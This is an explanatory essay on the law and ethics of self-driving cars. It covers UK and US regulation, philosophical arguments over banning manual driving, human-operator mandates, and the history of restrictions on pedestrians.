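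The immunity has exceptions. It ends if the car asks the person to take over and they don't do so within a set period. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person chooses to leave the car there. People also lose it if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it isn't authorised to. Because the immunity covers only how the car drives, someone who is drunk or unlicensed can still commit an offence by sitting behind the wheel. Anyone who claims the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time.

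The Act deals with crimes, while an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. Under its first part, *Automated vehicles*, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The person in the driving seat can claim too. If the technician crashed through her own mistake, she would normally have nobody to sue, but if the car caused the crash while driving itself, its insurer would have to compensate her.

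She would lose that claim if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate. The 2018 law therefore has a rule for people who trust the machine too much, but none for people who refuse to use it. The 2024 Act judges machines against human drivers, the reverse of Abbott's proposal. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the text quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

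Under the two laws together, a crash that could give a driver a criminal record could instead bring a user-in-charge an insurance payout. This gives people a reason to let the car drive, although neither law makes manual driving legally riskier than it was before. If driverless cars become common, the difference could encourage people to stop driving even if no court decides that driving is careless.

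So far this has had little practical effect. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the sections containing the immunity didn't take effect then. The government also needs both Houses of Parliament to approve a statement of safety principles, which will guide its decisions about which cars to authorise. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the industry body ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Only someone in an authorised car can have the immunity, so it probably protected nobody at that point.

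London's first robotaxi service uses Wayve's cars on Uber's app and runs under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. A separate permit scheme for driverless taxis opened in May 2026, but no operator had used it by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

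## Whether manual driving should be outlawed

Legislators considering a ban on manual driving would have to decide whether people should be free to drive, a question that insurers and courts could leave open even if they made driving expensive. Several philosophers think a ban will be right once driverless cars are good enough, mainly because human drivers endanger others.

### The moral case for a ban

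Sparrow and Howard, who expect lawsuits to create pressure for a ban, also think that a ban would be justified. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it.
2. Once driverless cars endanger others less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel exposes others to an avoidable risk.
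3. Exposing others to avoidable risk on the road is wrong, which is why the public supports laws against drunk driving.
4. Manual driving will therefore be wrong in the same way, and the law should forbid it.

They call the human driver in such a world "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". If a software fault made a robotaxi crash as often as human drivers do, regulators would take it off the road, and a crash harms its victims just as much when a person is driving.

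The argument is about third-party risk, the danger an activity imposes on people who did not choose it. It therefore doesn't apply to someone racing alone on a private track.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, defend the third step more carefully. They argue that if two ways of doing something are equally available, about equally effective and about equally burdensome, we must choose the one that is significantly less likely to kill or injure other people. They count even a 5% or 10% difference in risk as significant. The example of drunk driving supports extending this duty to cases where the safer option is modestly more burdensome, because we expect people to stay sober or wait for a lift even though it is a nuisance.

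They conclude that driving will be wrong once driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and are less dangerous to others. They mean level 5 cars, which can go wherever a person could drive. Today's robotaxis stay within mapped areas, and a mile in a Waymo costs about five times as much as a mile in an average new car. So by their argument, very little of the driving that people do now is wrong.

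Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also defend a future ban, but only in regular traffic. They expect car enthusiasts to resist, and propose a way to reconcile the ban with many people's fondness for driving. Bhargava and Berkey would let people keep driving on racetracks and private roads. Enthusiasts could then drive as a hobby, as many riders kept riding after cars replaced horses for transport.

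### Risks that people already accept

Governments already let people impose avoidable risks on each other. Lower speed limits would save lives, but most countries set their limits above the safest level because slow journeys have drawbacks too. Sparrow and Howard admit that this fits badly with their first step. They answer that the public tolerates the risks it considers necessary for convenient travel and resents the rest. A higher speed limit saves people time, whereas the technician would save little or none by steering a car that could steer itself.

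That is a good answer if she drives only to get to work. It is weaker if she enjoys driving, because taking the risk then gives her a pleasure that the machine can't. Bhargava and Berkey treat the loss of that pleasure as modest, and point out that nobody would excuse a drunk driver for having enjoyed the drinks.

Others object that the added risk is too small to justify a ban. *Self-driving Cars and the Right to Drive* starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which it takes to mean that the state may forbid only what violates other people's rights. On this view, a person who chooses to drive violates nobody's rights, so no law may force her to use a driverless car. People impose small, unnecessary risks on each other all the time, such as when a jogger who could have used a treadmill at home might knock someone over on the pavement.

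The paper's best argument compares driving to work with driving for fun. Someone who goes for a Sunday drive could have stayed at home and watched television, which endangers nobody, so all of the drive's risk is unnecessary. If she drives to work instead of riding in a driverless car, only the extra risk of driving herself is unnecessary. At the rates used earlier, 4 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 82% fewer for driverless cars, a million Sunday drives of 10 miles would add 40 injury crashes, while a million commutes of the same length would add about 33. Since the commute adds less unnecessary risk, it is hard to see how it could wrong anyone if the Sunday drive doesn't.

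Bhargava and Berkey accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They think driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. Few people would agree, and anyone who finds nothing wrong with a Sunday drive has a reason to doubt Bhargava and Berkey's principle.

Müller and Gogoll reply that the risk isn't negligible. They argue this with a thought experiment about a hand grenade, and add that people don't accept such risks without some form of compensation. The size of the risk depends on whether we count one trip or all of them. At the national death rate, a 10-mile trip has about a one in ten million chance of involving a death, which most people would ignore. Over all the miles Americans drive in a year, the same rate means about 34,000 deaths. Many of those killed are the drivers themselves, so the third-party share is smaller, but a legislator has to consider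 all the trips together.

Drivers compensate each other in a way, since each accepts some danger from the others in return for being free to drive. This exchange is fair between two drivers, but not to a child on the pavement, who doesn't drive. It would also stop being fair to people who switched to driverless cars, because they would still face the danger without using the freedom. The technician would therefore have a weaker claim to impose this risk as more people gave up driving, even if she drove as well as ever.

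The comparison with drunk driving also depends on whether we count added crashes or compare crash rates as ratios. If drinking makes a driver three times as likely to crash, it adds 8 injury crashes per million miles. Driving sober instead of riding in an automated car adds about 3.3, or 1.4 for the careful driver imagined earlier. But the average sober driver has over five times as many crashes per mile as the automated car, which is a larger ratio than the one between drunk and sober drivers. Bhargava and Berkey say their argument doesn't require the two risks to be equally large. Still, a ban on sober driving would prevent less harm per mile than the ban on drunk driving does, and it would restrict far more people.

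### Careful drivers and poor ones

A careful driver might ask why she should give up driving because of other people's crashes. Sparrow and Howard recognise the problem, since a driverless car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. Someone who cares only about total harm would bring in driverless cars as soon as they are safer than the average driver. If we owe duties to each individual, we might wait until the cars are safer than nearly everyone, because careful people would otherwise be safer driving themselves.

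They expect the difference not to matter for long, because a machine that can beat the average driver should soon beat the best one. They also think governments should look at total harm when public health is at stake. Drink-driving laws already ignore individual differences, since someone who drives unusually well after three beers is still over the limit. Waymo's record suggests that its cars already injure people less often than most careful drivers do, at least on city streets, but there is too little evidence on deaths to support a ban on manual driving.

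North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a survey by City, University of London, in which 61% of people said that driverless cars would have to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never cause a serious collision. Only 18% were comfortable with cars as safe as the average driver. The survey was about allowing driverless cars on the road at all, and people would presumably set a higher standard for making anyone use them.

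A ban would also cost some people much more than others. Even at the fare McKinsey hopes for in 2035, the technician would pay about $5,200 a year more for rides than for driving her old car, which is not a modest cost for her. Bhargava and Berkey would therefore let her keep driving, because their principle depends on what each person would have to pay. A fare 25% higher might be a modest cost for a rich person but not for a poor one, so the rich would have a duty to stop driving before the poor did.

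Bhargava and Berkey think that if a driver wrongly buys a new manual car when a driverless one would have cost her about the same, she can't defend her later trips by saying that she has already paid for the car. In their view, all her future driving in that car would be wrong, even though it had become her cheapest option.

They accept that any general ban would need a transition period, perhaps a long one. In the meantime, governments could offer tax credits for driverless cars, tax new manual cars or buy old ones from their owners. A buyback would help the technician only if it paid for several years of rides, but the car may be worth less than one year's extra fares.

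### The freedom to refuse

In Rule 6 of its report, the German Ethics Commission called a legal duty to use driverless cars ethically questionable. It argued that people who take responsibility for their own actions are free to use a technology or not, and that compulsory automation would severely limit their opportunities to develop, including their enjoyment of driving. The commission concluded that a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify compulsion.

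The commission held that autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions. It argued that a state that imposed inescapable rules on large parts of life, supposedly for citizens' own good, would not be treating them as adults. It wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," and it wanted a democratic process to weigh the two while respecting basic rights.

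The commission's wariness of "pay as you drive" insurance follows from the same reasoning. A driver who pays more whenever she brakes hard may change how she drives, or stop driving, even if no law requires her to. If this argument is right, the technician's rising premiums would need some justification, just as a ban would.

Most of this is an argument against protecting people from themselves, while the case for a ban is about protecting others. The commission's own examples of unreasonable decisions are driving more aggressively and exceeding the advisory speed limit, and both can kill someone else. Elsewhere, the commission's Rule 4 does balance personal freedom against the freedom and safety of others. The commission also remarked that compulsory vaccination serves everyone's interests by reducing the overall risk of infection, although it harms a few people. Its conclusion was that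 safety can't "solely" justify compulsion, so safety combined with cheap and reliable alternatives perhaps could.

German law already combines freedom with responsibility in another way. Müller and Gogoll note that drivers on stretches of Autobahn without a speed limit can still be liable for a crash if their speed was a major cause. A country could treat manual driving the same way, allowing it but making drivers pay for more of the harm. This would respect the technician's choice, though money would be a poor remedy if she killed someone.

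*Ethical Issues Regarding “Autonomous Vehicles”* (2021), by the French government's digital ethics committee, CNPEN, recommends that private and shared cars always have both a manual and an automated mode. The committee wanted to preserve human control. Nobody controls an automated car at every moment, so people exercise control mainly by choosing when to use the automation, where to go and by which route.

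But the committee did not want people to choose freely how the machine drives. A user couldn't select an uncertified sporty mode, for example, because this might endanger others or make the car unpredictable. This is odd, since someone who wanted to drive like that could switch to manual. The committee evidently gave more weight to a person's freedom to drive than to her freedom to instruct a machine, but it didn't explain why the danger to others should count for less when she drives herself.

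CNPEN made a stronger argument about freedom of movement. It recommended that only the user should control a car's movements and door locks, unless public authorities intervene for a precise purpose under a specific law. The passenger of a car without manual controls cannot drive on if a company or government stops its software. This gives even people who dislike driving a reason to want a steering wheel, or at least strong legal limits on who can control the car.

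### A right to drive

Some drivers have organised to resist a ban on manual driving, although no government has yet proposed one. Alex Roy, an American writer who has set endurance driving records, founded the Human Driving Association in early 2018. According to UnHerd (2019), he was responding to a vision of dense cities full of driverless fleets. The association had 10,000 members by 2019.

*This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, by Roy in The Drive, calls for a steering wheel in every vehicle and a constitutional amendment creating a right to drive. It also describes driving as "a privilege, not a right", and wants harder licence tests and periodic retesting. These positions can be consistent if the amendment would only stop the state from refusing licences to people who drive well. Roy would then have to accept that some of the association's 10,000 members might fail the test.

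Roy also wants automation that lets people steer but "won't let us harm anyone else". He therefore agrees with Sparrow and Howard that drivers shouldn't endanger other people, but disagrees that this requires them to stop driving. In 2018 he objected that little evidence showed driverless cars were safer than human drivers. That was fair at the time, but Waymo's injury record has since weakened the objection.

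Engineers distinguish between sharing control, where the person and the machine steer together, and trading it, where one hands over to the other. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) draws on the three researchers' ten years of classroom debates with each other about which is better. Sparrow and Howard argue against traded control. If a system drives well 99.9% of the time, its supervisor will stop paying attention, and may then need from two seconds to more than thirty to understand what is happening on the road. This is a serious objection to cars that drive themselves but occasionally need a person to take over. It applies much less to Roy's proposal, since a person who is steering has to keep watching the road.

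If such assistance prevented half of human crashes, the average driver would have 2 injury crashes per million miles instead of 4, compared with 0.72 for the machine. That would remove more than half of the added risk, but she would still be nearly three times as dangerous as the machine. Assistance would have to prevent about 80% of human crashes to bring her within 10% of the machine's crash rate, which is about the largest gap Bhargava and Berkey would tolerate. The car would then have to override her often. Planetizen reports that the association also wants every future car to be drivable under complete human control, and a driver using that setting would have none of this protection.

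A right to drive is also hard to derive from existing rights. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried to base one on freedom of movement and failed, which is not surprising, since passengers in a driverless car can also move about, as long as the car goes where they tell it to. Kranak had more success with an argument from consequences, which took account of the harm that driving does to others. But a right based on consequences depends on the facts, and could become harder to defend as driverless cars improve.

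### Narrower bans

Sparrow and Howard doubt that any government could win support for banning all manual driving at once, because many people would still own cars that couldn't drive themselves, and some would be attached to them. Seidman and Gaon (2020), in *A Future without Human Driving*, want legislators to introduce a ban gradually, partly because driving is one of the few activities in which people of every kind have to accommodate one another. Narrower measures can be justified with fewer assumptions than a general ban.

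| Measure | What has to be true first | Who could still drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all manual driving | Machines are safer in nearly all conditions, everyone has an affordable alternative, and the added risk outweighs the freedom to drive | Nobody on public roads |
| No manual controls in new cars | Driverless cars go wherever buyers need to go, at about the same price | Owners of older cars |
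| No taking over from a car that can drive itself | The machine is safer on that trip | Owners of cars that can't drive themselves |
| Zones or lanes closed to manual driving | Removing human drivers brings a local benefit, and people have another way in | Everyone, elsewhere |
| Ban on high-risk drivers only | Courts can identify them fairly, and they have another way to travel | Everyone else |

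All five measures also depend on the premise that drivers have only a weak right to put others at avoidable risk, although a city might close a street just to reduce congestion, which wouldn't require that premise.

Sparrow and Howard think a ban on manual controls in new cars is one of the most likely measures. Bhargava and Berkey also support a ban on selling new manual cars, and compare it with compulsory vaccination, which works best when nearly everyone takes part. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On these figures, each extra percentage point would save about 110 lives a year up to 10%, and about 300 between 50% and 90%. The gain rises partly because driverless cars can coordinate with each other.

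Waymo's experience suggests that the benefits come sooner, since its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes while surrounded by human drivers. Nobody has yet shown that deaths fall by as much, but if they did, replacing a tenth of American driving would save about 2,800 lives a year instead of 1,100. A country could then gain most of the benefit from people who switch willingly, and would have less reason to force the rest.

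Another weakness of the comparison with vaccination is that a vaccination takes a few minutes, while a ban on manual cars would permanently change something many people do every day. This difference counts against Bhargava and Berkey's argument that a sales ban is easier to justify than compulsory vaccination because it puts nothing into anyone's body and exposes people to no new kind of risk.

A sales ban would not affect the technician for years, since she buys old cars. About half of American vehicles would still have steering wheels nine years after the ban began, and more if people rushed to buy manual cars beforehand. Eventually, the second-hand cars she could afford would be driverless too. If they were only level 4, she could get stuck at the edge of their mapped area, so a ban makes sense only when driverless cars can go nearly everywhere.

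Sparrow and Howard also suggest forbidding people to take over from a car that can drive itself. This would burden drivers least, because they already have the safer alternative and would lose only the driving itself. But the law would need exceptions for emergencies and for conditions in which the car drives worse than a person, such as ice, which is Abbott's example. It could also backfire by giving people who like to drive now and then a reason to buy an old car that can't drive itself. They would then do all of their own driving instead of some of it.

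Authorities can close a zone or a lane to manual driving without believing that driving is wrong in general, just as they closed motorways to horses without believing that riding was wrong. The fairness of the measure depends on timing. If a three-lane road gives one lane to driverless cars when they make up 10% of the traffic, the other 90% has to fit into two lanes, and each carries 35% more traffic than before. Human drivers avoid this extra crowding only when about a third of the traffic is driverless. Cities could instead close areas to driverless cars, which CNPEN mentioned as one way to avoid situations in which a car's software would have to choose between victims.

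The narrowest measure would apply only to dangerous drivers. The North Dakota University System suggests starting with people whose risk is well above average, such as those who drink or have certain medical conditions. In the invented city used earlier, reckless or impaired people drove 5% of the miles and had half of the crashes. Replacing only their driving with machines would prevent about 60% of the crashes that a general ban would prevent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because courts usually identify these drivers only after an arrest or a crash, and some would keep driving illegally. But robotaxis would make it easier for a judge to take away someone's licence, because people without one could more easily keep their jobs.

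## What lawmakers have done so far

In 2025 and 2026, American lawmakers mostly argued about whether a vehicle may drive itself with nobody on board to take over, rather than about the various bans on manual driving that philosophers have proposed. Some of their measures help driverless cars, and others protect people who drive for a living. None of the measures described here would stop the technician from driving her own car.

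In the United States, the federal government sets the standards for building vehicles, while states license drivers and write most traffic rules. A national ban on steering wheels in new cars would therefore be up to the federal government, but a ban on driving cars people already own would mainly be up to the states.

### Cars without steering wheels

American safety standards are written for cars with human drivers. They require a brake pedal, mirrors and wipers, for example, so a company needs an exemption or a rule change to sell a car without them.

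NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028. An earlier exemption had let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles but not charge for rides. The new one covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, though Zoox had only 105 at the time.

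To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. This finding was more about the vehicle than how well it drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA noted there are no performance requirements for automated driving systems, and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. It could check that the car stops in a short enough distance, but the standards don't cover whether it brakes at the right moment. NHTSA can still investigate dangerous driving and oversee recalls, and it will authorise Zoox's operations in stages.

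NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards. This matters for step 3 because a legislature that banned manual driving on safety grounds would need an official way to tell which machines were safe enough to replace people, and the American government may not have one before 2029.

NHTSA has also begun changing the standards themselves. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) lists proposals from March to June that would no longer require cars without manual controls to have a gear display, windscreen wipers or a brake pedal. At the end of July these were still proposals, and NHTSA was planning similar changes to the rules on mirrors, lights and sun visors. If it completes them all, companies may no longer need individual exemptions or be bound by the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla hasn't applied for an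 exemption for its two-seat Cybercab, and Axios thinks it is now unlikely to.

These changes would make steering wheels optional in driverless cars without restricting cars that have them. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says automated cars with manual controls will still have to meet all their existing requirements. The technician would notice a difference only if so many buyers chose cars without steering wheels that manufacturers stopped offering cars with them.

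On 24 June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global technical regulation for automated vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain. The working party also amended about 90 other regulations to deal with driverless vehicles. The new regulation will have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes its own version, which could take years.

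Another federal proposal affects ordinary cars and may harm human drivers in the long run. New cars were due to have automatic emergency braking that also detects pedestrians by September 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a safety group, found this hard to reconcile with the government's haste to deploy driverless cars, which also use automatic braking. During the delay, people will go on having crashes that their cars could have prevented, which will make the case for replacing human drivers look stronger than it would otherwise.

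### Bills in Congress

The main bill on driverless cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced in the House of Representatives on 5 February 2026. The text is in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would have four main effects:

- A manufacturer could sell a driverless car only after preparing a "safety case", a document that sets out the evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
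- No federal safety standard could require manual controls in a car designed to be driven only by a machine, as long as passengers could tell it to stop safely and then get out.
- States could not ban the sale of a vehicle that has a safety case.
- Companies would have to report their crashes and, for about five years, the miles their cars drive.

The second provision would prevent NHTSA from adopting CNPEN's recommendation that every automated car should have a manual mode. But it would partly address the committee's concern about freedom of movement, since passengers could always stop the car and get out. The mileage reports would let people work out crash rates for Waymo's American competitors too.

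It is less clear whether states could still require a person on board. The law firm Sidley, in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, reads the January draft as preventing states from restricting these vehicles once they have a safety case. But the clause it quotes is about making and selling vehicles, and a state could argue that requiring a person on board regulates how they are used. The clause also doesn't protect human drivers, since it forbids states to ban the sale of driverless cars but doesn't mention manual ones.

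A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). An industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for it, while unions had opposed it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). By mid-June the committee responsible had still not reached a bipartisan agreement.

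A separate draft would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. The higher limit is only about 0.6% of the new vehicles Americans buy each year.

Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further. On 22 May, the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the bill's rules for driverless trucks and buses, although the vote was in committee, not the full House as the title implies. Manufacturers would have to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would still need a person on board.

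The trucking rules began as a separate bill that would have overridden state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* suggests that the committee's version could still override some state and local rules.

The full House never voted on the bill. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress, when unfinished bills lapse. Davis works for Transportation for America, which wants lawmakers to abandon the bill, largely because of how it would spend money on roads. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to take over the committee in January, says lawmakers won't start from scratch, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to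 Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The trucking rules may therefore return in 2027.

A federal driverless-car bill in 2017 and 2018 never reached the Senate floor because safety advocates, cities and trial lawyers had too many concerns, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. If Congress takes nine years or more to agree on how to allow driverless cars, it is unlikely to ban human-driven cars quickly.

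States have made smaller changes. California lawmakers passed a measure that makes companies responsible for their self-driving cars' traffic violations, through notices to the operator. An incident in San Bruno showed the need for this, when police couldn't work out how to ticket a robotaxi for an illegal U-turn. R Street Institute's *Self-Driving Cars Becoming Unstoppable*, an opinion piece from a think tank that favours light regulation, treats the measure as a sign of acceptance. The year before the measure passed, the legislature failed to pass a bill that would have let cities limit or ban the cars on their streets.

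### Requiring a person on board

A human-operator mandate is a law requiring a qualified person aboard a vehicle that can drive itself. Most recent proposals are for trucks. Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute lists many of these proposals and argues against them in *Embracing the future* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* mentions broader proposals in Massachusetts and Washington state.

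| Place | Who would need a person on board | Progress reported by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds | Governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 |
| Maryland | Large commercial driverless vehicles | Teamsters union testified in favour |
| Colorado | Commercial driverless vehicles over 26,000 pounds, if voters agreed | Bill proposed |
| Alaska | Commercial self-driving vehicles | House advanced a bill |
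| Iowa, Indiana and New York | Similar to Maryland | Bills introduced |
| Massachusetts and Washington state | All driverless vehicles | Proposals considered |

The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, said California's 2024 bill would save "hundreds of thousands of good-paying union jobs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing agencies were better placed to oversee safety.

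Norman objects that these laws require a person on board instead of setting a performance standard. If a truck is dangerous without a driver, it shouldn't be on the road, and if it is safe, paying someone to sit in it only makes freight more expensive. This argument is good for an ordinary truck on a motorway but weaker for a school bus or a chemical tanker, where somebody may have to lead children to safety or warn people about a leak, whether or not a person was driving. Perhaps that is why even the BUILD America 250 Act, which the industry largely supports, requires a person in those two cases.

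Unions have also campaigned against robotaxis. At a hearing in Boston, city councillor Julia Mejia told Waymo's representatives that its service would let people "choose to not support humans". In Washington, D.C., a proposed bill would legalise commercial driverless cars but charge $6 million, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Self-driving vehicles Archives*. Unions still opposed the bill in July 2026 and rallied against it that autumn. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to ban autonomous vehicles altogether, saying they are unsafe and would be terrible for working people.

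On the day in September 2026 when Wayve's robotaxis began carrying passengers in London, the GMB union called for a slower rollout to allow more time to plan for the effect on taxi and private-hire drivers. O'Malley (2026), in *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*, also mentions reports that the team around the Labour politician Andy Burnham was more sceptical of the cars than Keir Starmer's had been. The 2024 Act already provides a way to authorise driverless cars, so a sceptical government could slow them down just by taking longer to authorise them.

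These campaigns aim to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but they could also keep the technician and many other people driving by keeping robotaxis expensive. Suppose the law required an attendant who costs $25 an hour, in a robotaxi that averages 15 miles an hour. That would add about $1.67 to each mile, even without counting miles driven without a passenger, and raise McKinsey's hoped-for fare from $1.32 to $2.99. Using AAA's costs, someone with a new car would then save money by switching to robotaxis only if she drove less than about 3,150 miles a year, instead of 8,300.

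### Why drivers have the votes

In a September 2025 poll by The Argument, 28% of Americans wanted their city or town to allow self-driving cars, while 41% wanted it to ban them. No group had a majority in favour, and many older people were strongly opposed. Support was higher in the West, where more people have seen the cars.

The poll was about allowing machines to drive, so it doesn't measure how many people want to keep the option of driving themselves. But people who would ban driverless cars from their town are unlikely to vote to make them compulsory. The Argument's writer found that some of the hostility comes from a fear that the cars will go straight from "permitted" to "required", so the article promises drivers that they can keep their trucks. It would, however, take licences more readily from repeat drunk drivers and from older people who can no longer drive safely. A government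 that wants people to accept driverless cars has a similar reason to promise that they can keep driving.

Drivers also far outnumber non-drivers, since nearly nine in ten Americans of driving age hold a licence. Many have thousands of dollars invested in a car. If a legislature banned manual driving, drivers would know what they had lost and whom to blame, but the people whose lives the ban saved would not know it had saved them.

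American drivers have defeated a safety rule before. New cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the system. In 1984, New York became the first state to make people wear seat belts, and nearly every other state followed. Most Americans still weren't wearing them at the time, so a law can change a habit that most people still have. But giving up driving would be a much greater sacrifice than fastening a belt, which takes a few seconds.

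The politics of driving could change slowly if fewer people learn to drive. Suppose 90% of voters drive, and new voters replace one-sixtieth of the electorate each year. If nobody who turned 18 after 2035 learned to drive, and existing drivers kept driving, drivers would still be a majority until the early 2060s. They could lose that majority sooner if many of them switched to robotaxis and stopped caring about the right to drive. Politicians would also hear less from unions once most professional drivers had lost their jobs.

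Lawmakers could also avoid a fight with drivers by exempting them. A law that ended the issuing of new licences after a certain date would let the technician and everyone else who could already drive continue to do so, and would mostly affect people too young to vote.

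## Whether walking could be restricted too

Lawmakers could limit where people may walk, and engineers could design streets that make walking slow and unpleasant. Both happened in the twentieth century, when ordinary cars arrived. But lawmakers couldn't phase walking out by refusing licences to the next generation, because nobody needs a licence to walk.

### How walkers lost the street

In the 1910s, Americans crossed city streets wherever they liked and let their children play in them. In 1914, a safety campaign in Rome, New York, asked people not to "manicure your nails on the street car tracks", according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*.

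The courts mostly sided with walkers. In *Street Rivals* (2007), Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, quotes a judge who ruled in 1913 that Chicago's streets belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists". Another Illinois judge struck down a city's rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Juries usually made the driver pay, whoever was at fault.

Traffic probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, at least three times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. Many people wanted to slow the cars down. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off car engines at 25 mph. The local car trade paid for a huge campaign against the idea, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Norton argues that the industry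 learned from this scare to change people's minds about what streets were for.

Rules alone had achieved little. Cities began painting crosswalks in 1915, but most people ignored them, and in Kansas City some women used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the road. Ridicule worked better. Car clubs and safety campaigners popularized the word "jaywalker", meaning someone who didn't know how to walk in a city, from "jay", a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking, and at a parade in New York a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

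Los Angeles used both law and ridicule to control how people crossed the street. From January 1925, pedestrians downtown had to cross at crosswalks and obey the signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station explained the rules. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, to embarrass them in front of passers-by as they returned to the kerb. Other cities copied the Los Angeles code.

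The industry also influenced the news. Its national association gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then sent back statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms came back, one of its leaders had announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault.

Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this outcome. The vote in Cincinnati counts somewhat against that view, even allowing for the money spent on it. But his history shows that an industry can turn a normal way of walking into an offence within about fifteen years, which supports step 4.

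The first restrictions on walking worked largely because people feared cars. The Los Angeles code let people stop traffic by raising a hand where there was no signal, but hardly anyone did because nobody believed the cars would stop. Driverless cars do stop, so the industry would have to restrict walkers without relying on that fear.

### Motorways

Pedestrians are banned from motorways entirely. The United Nations convention on road traffic, agreed in Vienna in 1968, bars them, along with animals and bicycles. In Britain, the *Special Roads Act 1949* had already let authorities reserve a road for certain classes of traffic. Pedestrians were the last of the nine classes in the Act, and motorways admit only the first two, according to the enthusiasts' page *Special Roads*.

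Most motorways were new roads, so walkers lost few routes they had been using. Before an authority could convert an existing road into a motorway, the Act required the minister to be satisfied that the excluded traffic, including walkers, had another "reasonably convenient route" or didn't reasonably need one.

This is a fair model for restricting walkers, but the exception could matter a great deal if robotaxis become cheap. If hardly anyone still walked along a road, a minister could decide that walkers no longer needed a route there, and the few who remained would lose theirs.

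### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that walkers and drivers play a similar game at crossings. The walker can wait or step out, and the driver can keep going or stop. The table gives invented figures for the time lost, in seconds.

| | Driver keeps going | Driver stops |
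|---|---|---|
| Walker waits | Walker loses 20, driver loses none | Walker loses 5, driver loses 10 |
| Walker steps out | Crash | Walker loses none, driver loses 10 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the walker waits and the driver keeps going, or the walker steps out and the driver stops. Local custom helps decide which happens. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of Rome, where residents cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate.

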